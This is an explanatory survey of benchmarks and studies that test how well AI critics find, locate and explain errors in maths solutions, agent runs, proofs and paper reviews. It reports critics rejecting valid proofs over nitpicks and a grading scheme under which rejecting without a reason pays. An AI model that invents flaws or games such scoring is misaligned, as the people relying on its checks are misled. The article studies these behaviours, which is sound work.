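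F1 still treats some different kinds of wrong answer the same. If the first error is in step 3, a critic that names step 4 gets no more credit than one that returns −1, even though only the first detected an error. A critic that names step 1 also gets no credit, but it may have both reported an error that isn't there and missed the real one.

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, three reward models trained on Math-Shepherd-style labels averaged between 27% and 32%. A reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training as a critic, reached 87.9%. Because a model scored that high two years ago, ProcessBench probably can't separate today's best models, but it is still useful for comparing training methods. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reported that its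 method beat a conventionally supervised reward model in the same set-up by 9.2%. An older model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, had the best overall result in that comparison, helped by additional large-scale step labels. A model trained on guessed labels scored very low. Good step labels evidently still matter for finding the faulty step, even after several years of work on replacing them.

### Helping a model find its own errors

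ProcessBench gives the critic a solution that another model has already divided into steps. A model's own reasoning is usually one long stream of text without obvious boundaries between steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing the reasoning beforehand makes errors easier to find. They prompted each model repeatedly for one observation, calculation or deduction at a time. When the final answer was wrong, they told the model so and asked for the number of the first faulty step. For comparison, they had the same models reason in ordinary prose and quote the faulty passage.

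Eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters were tested on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model had to choose a point in the text from which it could safely restart, meaning that everything before that point was free of errors. The models succeeded 60 to 80% of the time when the text was written as separate thoughts, and 30 to 45% of the time when it was ordinary prose, where they tended to choose a point too late.

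A model that always blamed its first thought would score 100% on this measure, because nothing comes before it. Samanta and colleagues checked for this and found that the larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, so they weren't just playing safe. The reference itself is shakier. It came from three other language models, which all named the same step only 51% of the time, and when they disagreed the researchers took the earliest step any of them had named. The comparison between separate thoughts and prose is therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves. (Models can correct an answer far more reliably once they have the right location, as experiments on repair also show.)

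The models did much worse when they first had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong. They flagged 68% of the wrong answers, but also a third of the right ones. Sometimes a model judged its answer wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. In runs that ended this way, the model had made correct answers wrong at a rate of 51% and fixed wrong ones at a rate of 2%. The researchers got better results by ignoring these doubts and going back to the model's original answer.

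In a follow-up, *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the same group trained a model using its own guesses about where its first error occurred. The model goes back to the point before the suspected thought, tries several new continuations, and learns from which of them succeed. This worked better than restarting from a random thought, which suggests that the guesses contain information about where the reasoning went wrong, even though many are wrong.

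### The critique vector

A model can also detect an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. In one case the mistake led the reasoning to $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. On grade-school problems, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did this in 55 to 78% of cases and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%.

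The effect persisted on new problems that had never been public, which suggests that it doesn't come from memorised answers. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question and left the model only the corrupted reasoning, so the models were probably not ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again at the end.

To find what the models were doing internally, Phan and colleagues compared two runs on each of 1,000 problems, one with a planted mistake and one without. Both runs ended with the right answer. While a model writes, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the final answers of each kind of run and called the difference between the two averages the critique vector. The words closest to this vector in the models' vocabularies include "Wait", "Nope" and "However".

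Adding the vector to a model's internal state made the model better at finding errors in other solutions. On ProcessBench, accuracy on faulty solutions rose by about 5 percentage points in all four models, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The gain was similar on BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of faulty reasoning on other kinds of problem, where Qwen3-4B rose from 52% to 56%. In one example there, a model had accepted 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. With the vector added, it worked out that the sum was 29 and rejected the step.

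The vector's gain is unlikely to come only from a greater tendency to object, because accuracy on faulty solutions requires identifying the exact step. The models did reject more correct solutions in a few settings, including with Qwen3-4B, but the losses were small and F1 rose overall. The five-point gain is too small to turn a weak critic into a strong one.

### Long agent runs

A mathematical solution has perhaps ten steps, and an expert can check each one on the page. An agent that books flights or edits files may take many more steps, and whether one was a mistake can depend on what a website returned or what a company's rules allow. Some of an agent's mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

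*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human-labeled steps from 1,000 agent runs. A step gets +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

The researchers tested 20 models as critics. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended thinking, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of the runs. The rule about dependent steps accounts for part of this gap. Suppose a run has ten steps, the first mistake is in step 3, and everything after it depends on that mistake. A critic that marks only steps 5 through 10 as wrong gets eight of the ten labels right, but a programmer relying on it would start debugging two steps too late.

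The score for first errors also has a weakness, because it counts a run without errors as a success if the critic objects to nothing. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, LLaMA-3.2-3B labelled only 44% of the steps correctly but scored 58% on first errors. Much of that score probably came from runs without errors. ProcessBench's F1 would reveal this problem by scoring runs with and without errors separately. Fan and colleagues also found that even the best critics labelled steps as correct too readily and often confused harmless exploration with error.

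Disagreement over the human labels limits how well any critic can score. Two annotators who had seen labels suggested by three language models agreed on 89.1% of the steps before discussing their differences. When other annotators relabelled 100 runs without these suggestions, they agreed with the original labels 84% of the time. A critic's score of 81.6% is therefore close to the rate at which people agree with each other, at least on individual steps.

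Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether AI critics can find the decisive mistake, using only runs that are known to have failed. In each run, several language models worked together on a task, and people marked which model made the decisive mistake and at which step. In the original experiments, critics identified the marked step in 25.5% of runs on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

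*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of eleven newer models on 126 of these runs. GPT-5.5 did best, naming the marked step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. Its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. Methods that looked only at the structure of a run, such as which steps depend on which, reached 21.1% at most. Two later models tested outside the panel, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated trials. Some of the misses are due to problems with the marks themselves.

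### Scoring well without reading the run

If the marked step is usually in the same place, a critic can score well by always naming that place. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested three rules that always name the first, middle or last step, respectively, regardless of the run's content. They subtracted the best rule's accuracy from that of the method under test, so a method that only exploits position scores at or near zero.

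Most of their own data came from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. Their main locating method picks the step at which the agent's internal state is least like its state in successful runs. They also tried language models as judges. For some of the benchmarks, the accuracies were as follows:

| Runs | Best fixed rule | Accuracy of the rule | Method tested | Accuracy of the method |
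|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama 8B agent | Last step | 96% | Internal state | 12% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B agent | Last step | 88% | Internal state | 53% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B agent | Last step | 67% | Internal state | 31% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen agent | Last step | 15% | Language model as judge | 32% |
| Who&When, the 126 runs used in CatchBench | First step | 16% | Language model as judge | 30% |

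The rule does so well on the Llama runs because most of these agents failed by giving up, for instance by handing the customer over to a human. Such a run contains no single action that made success impossible, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end. A judge that looks for the original cause will name an earlier step and be marked wrong. When the researchers explained the convention to one judge, its accuracy on the 8B airline runs rose from 41% to 85%, still slightly below the rule's. The judge had evidently been able to read the runs before the explanation but had been answering a different question.

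Position explains much less elsewhere. On the 126 Who&When runs, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while GPT-5.5 got 45.2% in CatchBench, about 29 points more. But some published methods do no better than the rule, including one that got 15.1% when run with its official code. On ProcessBench, the three rules score almost nothing. Naagarajan and Streif tested 30 pairs of method and benchmark, and only six showed a clear gain over position after correction for the number of tests. All six were language models judging ProcessBench solutions, which is good evidence that AI critics do read the steps when they check mathematics.

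Other fixed rules may do better than these three. In *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which marks faulty steps in reasoning about sound recordings, first errors cluster around steps 2 and 3, and the typical chain has only five steps. A critic that always named step 2 might therefore appear skilled. Naagarajan and Streif found that including the best fixed step number as a rule raised the baseline on both Who&When and ProcessBench, although the strongest systems still scored well above it. Researchers can calculate these baselines from the marked positions alone, and accuracy at locating errors is hard to interpret without them.

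### First errors and decisive errors

Even a critic that has read everything may find the first error without explaining the failure. In ProcessBench, 521 of the 2,221 faulty solutions, nearly a quarter, still reached the right final answer, so their first error didn't decide the outcome. This hardly matters for a proof, since a false step is a defect whatever follows. But someone who wants to know why an agent failed needs the step that caused the failure.

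Experiments can sometimes establish which step was decisive. For the τ-bench runs, Naagarajan and Streif checked whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal after each change the agent had made to the customer database. The decisive step is the first change after which they can't. This is much stronger evidence than an annotator's opinion, but only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. On those 66, the accuracy of always naming the last step fell to near chance.

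The share was 2% for the Llama 8B agent on retail tasks, 36% for the same agent on airline tasks, and 87% for GPT-4.1 on a newer set of telecom tasks. Many failures also have several causes. In TRAIL, another collection of agent runs, 81% of the runs contain more than one marked error, and the average is four. On a benchmark that marks only one step per run, a critic can name a real error in such a run and still score zero because the annotators chose a different one. The low accuracies on Who&When may therefore understate how often the critics say something true and useful.

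A critic that returns "step 7" may have found the marked error, found another error in the same step, or guessed. The step number alone doesn't show which. Checking the critic's reason as well would separate these cases, but would require annotating what is wrong with each marked step.

### Planted errors

Planting errors avoids many of these difficulties, because the researchers know exactly what they changed, but it creates others. CatchBench includes runs of coding agents in which the researchers altered one link between steps, for instance so that an agent appeared to read an outdated version of a file. They then tested whether the altered step could be found without understanding the run. The alteration broke a pattern that held throughout the clean data, and a simple check for that pattern found every altered step. A critic with a perfect score on these runs might therefore have learned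 only to recognise the researchers' edits.

Zhao and colleagues tried again with runs from τ-bench. They changed a value that the agent passed to a tool and recalculated the links from the edited record, which removed the giveaway. But nobody has confirmed by hand that the planted faults are real, so the researchers don't count results on either set as evidence about critics. The same benchmark has a similar giveaway in its data for checking whether agents have more permissions than they need. In one of the six sources for that data, the permission that the task requires always comes first in the list. A rule that keeps the first permission and flags the rest finds all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms.

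A model can also recover more easily from a planted error than from one of its own. In experiments by Phan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's distilled models usually reached the right answer despite a planted arithmetic error. But when the smallest of them reached a wrong conclusion through its own reasoning on the same kind of problem, its final answer was right only about one time in nine. One would expect this if models tend to make errors where they lack the knowledge to notice them. The model would hardly ever write "3 + 4 = 6" itself, so catching that error doesn't show that a critic can catch the errors the model does make.

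## Proof-checking tests that grade the reason as well as the verdict

Grading a critic's reasons requires a record of what is wrong with each answer. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts write this record for 888 proofs by language models, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. The resulting test, VerifierBench, gives each critic one score for its verdicts alone and another that also considers its reasons.

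### Fatal and recoverable errors

The experts recorded every error up to and including the first fatal one, which is an error that stops the proof from establishing its conclusion. They marked an error as recoverable if a small correction would fix it.

One of the proofs is of the classic result that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. Its argument is that a shortest curve must have the same curvature everywhere and must therefore be a circle. Step 9 is the conclusion that the circle is the shortest curve, which doesn't follow because nothing in the proof establishes that a shortest curve exists. By the same reasoning, 1 would be the largest positive whole number, because every other positive whole number is smaller than its own square and so can't be the largest. The experts marked step 9 as fatal. They marked step 5 as recoverable because its only error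 is a mix-up between two sign conventions for curvature.

If the first error is in step 5, a test that asks for the first error, as ProcessBench does, would give a critic credit for naming step 5 but not step 9.

Kong and colleagues chose proofs that are hard to judge. They had a model check each candidate several times, dropped the easy cases, and kept plausible proofs on which the model's verdicts varied. Critics would probably do better on an ordinary batch of proofs.

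### Half marks for any correct rejection

An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, grades the critiques by comparing them with the experts' notes. An objection counts as a match only if it points to a step the experts marked, gives essentially the same reason, and is supported by the text of the proof. The model's grades agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time. Comparing a critique with notes is much easier than finding the errors. When gpt-oss-120b worked as a critic, without the notes, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs.

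A critique of an invalid proof earns 1 if it finds every error that matters. It earns 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few false objections, 0.5 if it rejects the proof without finding the fatal error, and 0 if it accepts the proof. On the circle proof, those rules should produce these scores:

| Critique | Verdict only | Reasons included |
|---|---|---|
| "The proof is correct." | 0 | 0 |
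| "The proof isn't rigorous enough." | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions." | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Step 9 assumes that a shortest curve exists." | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both specific objections | 1 | 1 |

A vague doubt about an invalid proof therefore earns half a mark, and an invented reason earns at least as much. Rejecting a valid proof earns nothing. Suppose a critic is 80% sure that a proof is invalid but has no idea why. Its expected score is at least 0.4 if it rejects the proof and 0.2 if it accepts it, so it should reject. Rejecting has the higher expected score whenever the chance of an error is above two thirds.

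### How much the critics lose when their reasons count

Kong and colleagues tested eleven models. Here are four of them, with "xhigh" marking the setting at which GPT-5.5 reasons longest:

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs, reasons included | Average credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 |
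| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 |

The last column is the score with reasons divided by the share of invalid proofs rejected. Because critiques can earn partial credit, GPT-5.5's average of 0.75 doesn't show how many of its correct rejections had an adequate reason. GPT-5.5 could have found the fatal error every time and missed only minor ones, or half of its critiques could have been perfect while the other half missed the fatal error.

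Claude Opus 4.8 loses much less, but it accepts more than 60% of the invalid proofs. If the few errors it catches are the most obvious ones, they are probably also the easiest to explain. Its 0.92 therefore doesn't show that it would give better reasons than GPT-5.5 on the same proofs.

Across all eleven models, the score on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points when the grading counted reasons as well as verdicts. This is strong evidence that grading verdicts alone overstates how well critics check proofs. It is weaker evidence that critics are vague, because they can also lose credit for naming the wrong step, giving a false reason for the right step, overlooking a smaller error, or mixing a correct objection with invented ones. The published scores don't separate these failures from vague doubts.

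### Objections that are too strict

GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors. In one example, a critic rejects a sound argument about stability for using a standard approximation without deriving it again.

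Most of these objections seem to be nitpicks, although calling an equivalent formulation an error is closer to inventing a flaw. The critics may have objected partly because their instructions were to accept a claim only if the proof justified it and to judge gaps conservatively. But the experts had similar instructions and still accepted the proofs.

GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 proofs in which the experts had found errors. The largest group, 51 proofs, contained logical leaps without adequate justification. Part of the model's difficulty is therefore in judging which gaps matter, since it objected to some that any mathematician would fill in without thinking and accepted others that experts considered errors.

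Some of the accepted proofs may also have had only small defects, because the grader counts a proof as correct only if the experts found no errors, fatal or recoverable. Eleven of the 112 proofs contained a wrong reference, such as crediting an equation to step 4 when steps 2 and 3 had derived it. A critic that ignores such a slip in an otherwise sound proof gets the same score as one that misses a false theorem.

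Models that write better proofs tend to be stricter critics. On 31 problems that appeared in both the proof-writing and proof-checking tests, skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs and −0.49 with accepting valid ones. The two tendencies largely cancelled out, so the correlation with the overall checking score was only 0.21.

*LeanPRM* (October 2026) tested stronger models released since this test, GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), on proofs with labelled steps. A proof counted as correct only if a formal version passed the proof checker Lean and a reviewing model confirmed that the two versions matched. The four models' exact accuracy in labelling steps ranged from 71.7% to 80.3%. They can still improve at locating errors, but this score doesn't measure whether they gave the right reasons.

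### When a correct verdict comes with the wrong location

A test that doesn't grade reasons can still expose some lucky verdicts by checking whether the critic also located the error correctly. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores verdicts by binary accuracy and locations by exact accuracy, and uses both to test whether formal verification can supply checkable evidence of where a proof first fails.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows the gap clearly. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models of the time had written to recent olympiad problems. They accepted a step only if it was correct, was sufficiently justified, and did not depend on an earlier mistake.

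GPT-5 scored 89.5 for its verdicts and 69.7 for finding the first error, on the same kind of F1 that ProcessBench uses. Part of that difference comes from the prompts, because GPT-5 was asked to label every step for the verdicts but to give a single step number for the locations. Taking the locations from the step labels too raised the score for finding the first error to 75.7.

The published averages let us break down those two scores. GPT-5 accepted about 86% of the correct solutions and rejected about 94% of the flawed ones, but it correctly located the first error in only about 68% of the flawed ones. It therefore misidentified the first error in more than a quarter of the flawed solutions it rejected, though it may have found a genuine later error in some of these.

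Asking for a label on every step helped Gemini 2.5 Pro even more, raising its location score from 52.5 to 62.8, but it made several weaker models worse. Longer reasoning also helped, raising the open model gpt-oss-20B's score at labelling steps from 59.7 to 70.9, whereas a majority vote over as many as 16 short attempts made little difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that many short attempts can't replace a long one because a critic has to work through the steps in order.

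The weakest critics mostly failed by accepting nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B scored 28.2 for verdicts and 2.5 for locating errors. Seed-OSS-36B, a stronger open model, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation for only one input and then claimed it held for every input. The human grader pointed out this error, but Seed-OSS didn't mention it.

### Reasons outside mathematics

Proofs are unusual because experts can often agree on what is wrong with them. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) graded models' reasons in mathematics, medicine, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. They asked models whether each solution was flawed, then had another model judge whether the error named was equivalent to the one an expert had described.

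On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 gave similarly good verdicts, but GPT-4o was worse at naming the error. A test of verdicts alone would have ranked the three about equally. On mathematics questions that require theorems, however, the best score for naming errors was 0.87, as high as the best score for verdicts. (The two scores use different measures, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the share of unsupported verdicts.)

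The reference answers can be uncertain. On medical questions chosen to be difficult for models, a single clinician named the same error as the reference only 34% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model. On the science questions, the researchers showed o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked for the first error, and it agreed with the flawed solution's author in 79% of cases. A critic can therefore fail to match the reference because the reference is disputable or because the solution can reasonably be faulted in more than one place.

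In another part of the study, models had to check the reasoning in 294 arguments about Python programs, all of which had the right verdict but the wrong explanation. The best model identified what was wrong in 40% of cases, compared with a human baseline of 26%. This task is close to the grader's in VerifierBench, except that the models had no expert's notes. The models are from 2024 and 2025 and the subject is different, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the grader's 96.7%. But the 96.7% shouldn't be taken as evidence that models can reliably grade reasons when no expert has already found the error.

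### Noticing a problem and naming its cause

Critics in these tests are asked to look for errors. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, tested whether models object without being asked. They planted faulty assumptions in 4,623 requests for recommendations. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue the model can see doesn't list type sizes. The model should point this out rather than recommend a book and make up its type size.

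The researchers scored noticing a problem and naming its cause separately. On average, the eleven models noticed the problem in 51.5% of the requests. When they did, their explanations earned an average of 84% of the possible credit, and around 90% for the stronger models. Those models were rarely vague once they had objected. But the score for causes covers only problems that a model noticed, which may have been easier to explain.

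The models noticed some types of problem far more often than others. They objected to 77% of requests that relied on information missing from the catalogue or otherwise unavailable, but to only 10% of requests that left out something needed to choose, such as a request for a weight bench that will hold "my weight and the plates I'm using" without giving any weights. In such cases a model could ask a very specific question, but it usually just recommended something.

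On 400 matching requests without a planted fault, the models raised a false alarm only 0.55% of the time, so they weren't simply objecting at random. For seven models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 27% of the problems noticed in the reasoning never appeared in the answer. Like the models that silently corrected planted arithmetic mistakes, these models sometimes had a usable objection and didn't state it. So models do notice some of the errors they appear to miss, at least when nobody has asked for criticism.

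### When the critic has to supply a witness

Marro and colleagues' benchmark, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, has no expert notes for comparison. Eight models wrote 352 questions in 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer each other's. The model that wrote each question then acted as critic and either accepted an answer or objected to it. Each objection must include a witness and is valid only if a judge upholds that witness.

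The critic can claim that the answer contains an error, that the question is faulty, or that the answer is too obscure to check. A critic who claims obscurity has to say what is missing, so the judge can look for it in the answer and reject the objection if it is there.

After an objection, the critic and the answering model can debate for up to five turns each. The other models then vote. If they all agree, their decision stands. Otherwise, the case goes to people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science.

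The voting rules distinguish several failures that a simple verdict hides. An objection fails if the answer is wrong for a different reason than the critic gave, if the supposed error doesn't exist, or if it is only a very minor matter of presentation. On the circle proof, a critic that complained only about the sign convention would probably lose, whereas VerifierBench would give it half a mark.

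A critic that makes several claims wins if at least one identifies a real, substantial error. This could encourage critics to list every possible objection in case one is right. Marro and colleagues therefore let judges reject a critique for containing too many claims, though they saw no such "shotgun" critiques in practice.

In one dispute, an answer about a type of mathematical operator called a quantity the trace norm, and the critic replied that it was the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. If the operator's eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The answering model conceded, so a judge may have needed to read little else to reach a verdict. GPT-3.5, one of the judges, wrote that the criticism was valid but recorded the opposite verdict. A reader who saw only the verdict would have thought that GPT-3.5 disagreed with the critic.

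Critics raised specific objections to 618 of the 1,819 answers they received. After a debate, panels of model judges unanimously upheld 566 of these objections, or 92%, and rejected only ten. The panels may have upheld somewhat too many, since judges were told to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation, and a model may concede a point it could have defended.

### Why the results look so different

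Marro and colleagues also compared the critics' verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than any of the eight. Agreement ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. Even GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly, reached 0.95 as a critic. The researchers concluded that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. The results on VerifierBench look far less encouraging, and the difference has several causes.

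The mathematics was easier. By GPT-5.4's count, the four strongest models answered 97 to 99% of the questions correctly, and many of the wrong answers came from much weaker models. The test also included a question only if the model that wrote it had given an answer that survived criticism from every other model. Kong and colleagues instead selected proofs that looked plausible and had already produced inconsistent verdicts.

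The agreement rate also measures something less demanding. It compares verdicts, so a critic can agree with GPT-5.4 that an answer is wrong and still misidentify the error. In fact, it may not even show that critics can tell right answers from wrong ones. Marro and colleagues publish an F1 score beside each agreement rate, presumably in the usual sense of precision and recall combined. If all the agreed verdicts were of one kind, an agreement rate of a would give an F1 of

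2a / (1 + a)

For GPT-3.5, a rate of 0.953 gives 0.976, which matches the published F1, and the formula fits the other seven models to within about 0.001. The comparison therefore seems to consist almost entirely of objections or almost entirely of acceptances. If it consists of objections, it shows that they were usually justified, but not how many errors the critics missed.

To get some idea of how many errors the critics missed, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 look for contradictions among answers that no critic had refuted, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. It found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14.5 to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. These are minimum estimates of the errors missed, because two answers can agree and both be wrong.

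The tests also differ in who decides whether a critic has found an error. VerifierBench counts only the errors in the experts' notes, so a critic gets no credit for a real flaw that the experts overlooked. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a judge decides whether the critic's claim holds, so a critic can get credit for a newly discovered flaw. But if the critic accepts an answer, nobody checks it further, and the answering model gets credit even if the critic was mistaken.

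Only 44 of the disputes about answers reached human judges. When models made the final decisions instead, the ranking of the answering models hardly changed. This offers limited reassurance, since those 44 disputes make up only about 2% of the 1,897 results behind the ranking. Most of the evidence that the objections were sound comes from other language models, which may make the same mistakes as the critics.

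## Text analyses of how specific model-written criticism is

These benchmarks don't count vague doubts separately, so finding out how often models are vague requires reading the critiques. Most researchers who do this choose reviews of scientific papers, because some conferences and journals publish theirs. They usually use reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where they can compare what people and models wrote about the same paper and often read the authors' replies.

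### Making "more experiments are needed" checkable

The classic vague objection to a paper is that it needs more experiments. Suppose an imaginary paper claims that a new training method beats the old one by 0.6 percentage points. A reviewer could sharpen the objection in steps:

| Objection | What someone can check |
|---|---|
| More experiments are needed. | Nothing. No number of experiments would refute it. |
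| Section 4 needs more experiments. | Still nothing, though the authors know where to look. |
| Section 4 reports only one training run per method. | Whether there was only one run. |
| Runs of the old method differ by about a point, so a 0.6-point gain from one run each could be chance. | Whether the runs differ that much. |
| Train each method ten times. If the 95% interval for the gain stays above zero, this objection is answered. | The result of the experiment. |

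The third version can be false, unlike the first two. If an appendix reports ten runs, anyone can see that the reviewer made a mistake.

Rating scales for review comments give higher scores to more specific criticism. On the five-point actionability scale in *RbtAct* (2026), "improve experiments" gets a 1, while a 5 requires steps, locations, tests and the outcome that would resolve the issue. *ProReviewer* (2026) separately rates whether a comment shows where the problem is and whether it justifies the criticism. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) marks comments that make no claim "X" for actionability and verifiability instead of giving them a low score, so writing them may not lower a reviewer's score.

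Expert ratings are slow to collect, so many studies use a model trained to imitate them. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) compares one such model with human raters and reports a weighted kappa of 0.51 for actionability and 0.53 for grounding (whether a comment relates to a specific part of the paper). Both values are about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Scores from such models can be useful for comparing averages over thousands of comments, but they are a poor guide to any single comment.

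### Would the comment fit another paper?

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, had 40 language-processing researchers label the sentences of 380 human reviews of 100 papers. Separate annotators did the same for 60 reviews that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus wrote of 20 of those papers. A sentence counted as deficient if it was factually wrong, unconstructive, too subjective or unsupported. The annotators marked 14.0% of the models' sentences and 6.3% of the human reviewers' sentences as deficient. The most common fault in the models' deficient sentences was asking for work outside the paper's scope. The models also wrote objections that would fit most papers in the field, for example that a method's reliance on pretrained models might limit it where no such models exist.

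Du and colleagues observe that such vague comments protect a reviewer from expert-level mistakes, but vagueness seems to have protected the models very little. Inexpert statements make up about 0.9% of all sentences from models and 1.1% of those from people, and misunderstandings of the paper make up 1.4% for both. Du and colleagues report far fewer "inexpert statements" from models because their percentages are shares of the deficient sentences, and the models had more than twice as many of those.

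The same study, known as ReviewCritique after its data set, also measured how much each model repeated itself from paper to paper. Each sentence gets a score of

log(n / O) × log(m / R)

where n is the number of sentences in the review, O is roughly how many of them say the same thing, m is the number of papers, and R is roughly how many papers' reviews contain a similar sentence. The review's score is the average over its sentences. Take a review with ten different sentences in a set of 20 papers. With natural logarithms, a sentence that appears in no other review scores 6.9, one that appears in half of them scores 1.6, and one that appears in all of them scores 0.

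Human reviews averaged 6.04, compared with 4.09 for Claude Opus, 3.82 for Gemini and 3.34 for GPT-4. Length explains little of the gap, since the human reviews averaged 30 sentences and the models' 27. A bigger problem with the comparison is that many people wrote the human reviews, while each model's score comes from a single writer. One person who reviewed 20 papers would probably also repeat favourite phrases.

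*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) has figures that support this suspicion. A Claude-based reviewer used its most common phrase in 21.7% of its reviews of 60 papers, and a GPT-5.1-based reviewer did so in 13.3%. But among 2,000 ICLR reviews that appeared to be entirely AI-written, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, close to the 0.5% for other ICLR reviews. The difference in sample size makes the comparison rough, but much of the repetition probably comes from running one model with one prompt. A repeated sentence also isn't necessarily vague, since "The paper reports only one training run" could be true of all 20 papers.

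A more direct test is to compare a model's comments on one paper with a human review of another. If the comments are generic, they should match that review about as often as they match a review of the same paper. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-4. When the human review was of the same paper, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments on Nature journal papers and 39.23% of those on ICLR papers matched comments by an individual reviewer. When the review was of a different paper, the share fell to 0.43% for the Nature journals, even though both papers came from the same journal and broad field, and to 3.91% for ICLR.

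This shows that the matching comments were mostly about the paper in question, but it can't show the same for the 42% of GPT-4's comments on the Nature papers that matched no human reviewer's. Liang and colleagues also found signs of stock advice. GPT-4 was about twice as likely as human reviewers to ask for more data sets, a request that fits almost any paper. Human reviewers were nearly seven times as likely as GPT-4 to ask for ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. In their survey of 308 researchers who received GPT-4's feedback on their own papers, about 64% found it more specific than feedback from at least some peer reviewers, but vagueness was still a leading complaint.

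### Claims, evidence and reasons

An objection can name a section and still give no reason. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, looked for reasons by using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In the example above, the parts would be:

- Claim: the gain may be due to chance.
- Data: Section 4 reports one run per method.
- Warrant: one run can't separate a small gain from random variation.
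- Backing: in published repeats, runs of the old method differ by about a point.
- Rebuttal: one run might be enough for a five-point gain, but this one is 0.6.

Each weakness a reviewer listed got 1 point if it was only a claim, 2 if it included data, 3 for a warrant, 4 for backing and 5 for a rebuttal. A weakness with several of these parts got the score of the highest one.

Yang and colleagues applied this to 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions with 46,748 human reviews. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, wrote one review of each paper from its full text, using a prompt based on ICLR's standard instructions. For 600 papers, split evenly between accepted, rejected and withdrawn, it wrote another from an "expert" prompt. This emphasised the importance of the research, alternative explanations, and whether the methods and evidence supported the claims. The averages for those 600 papers were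 as follows:

| Measure | Human reviewers | Gemma, standard prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument score (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Weaknesses about concepts, significance or limitations | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Questions that point towards a revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

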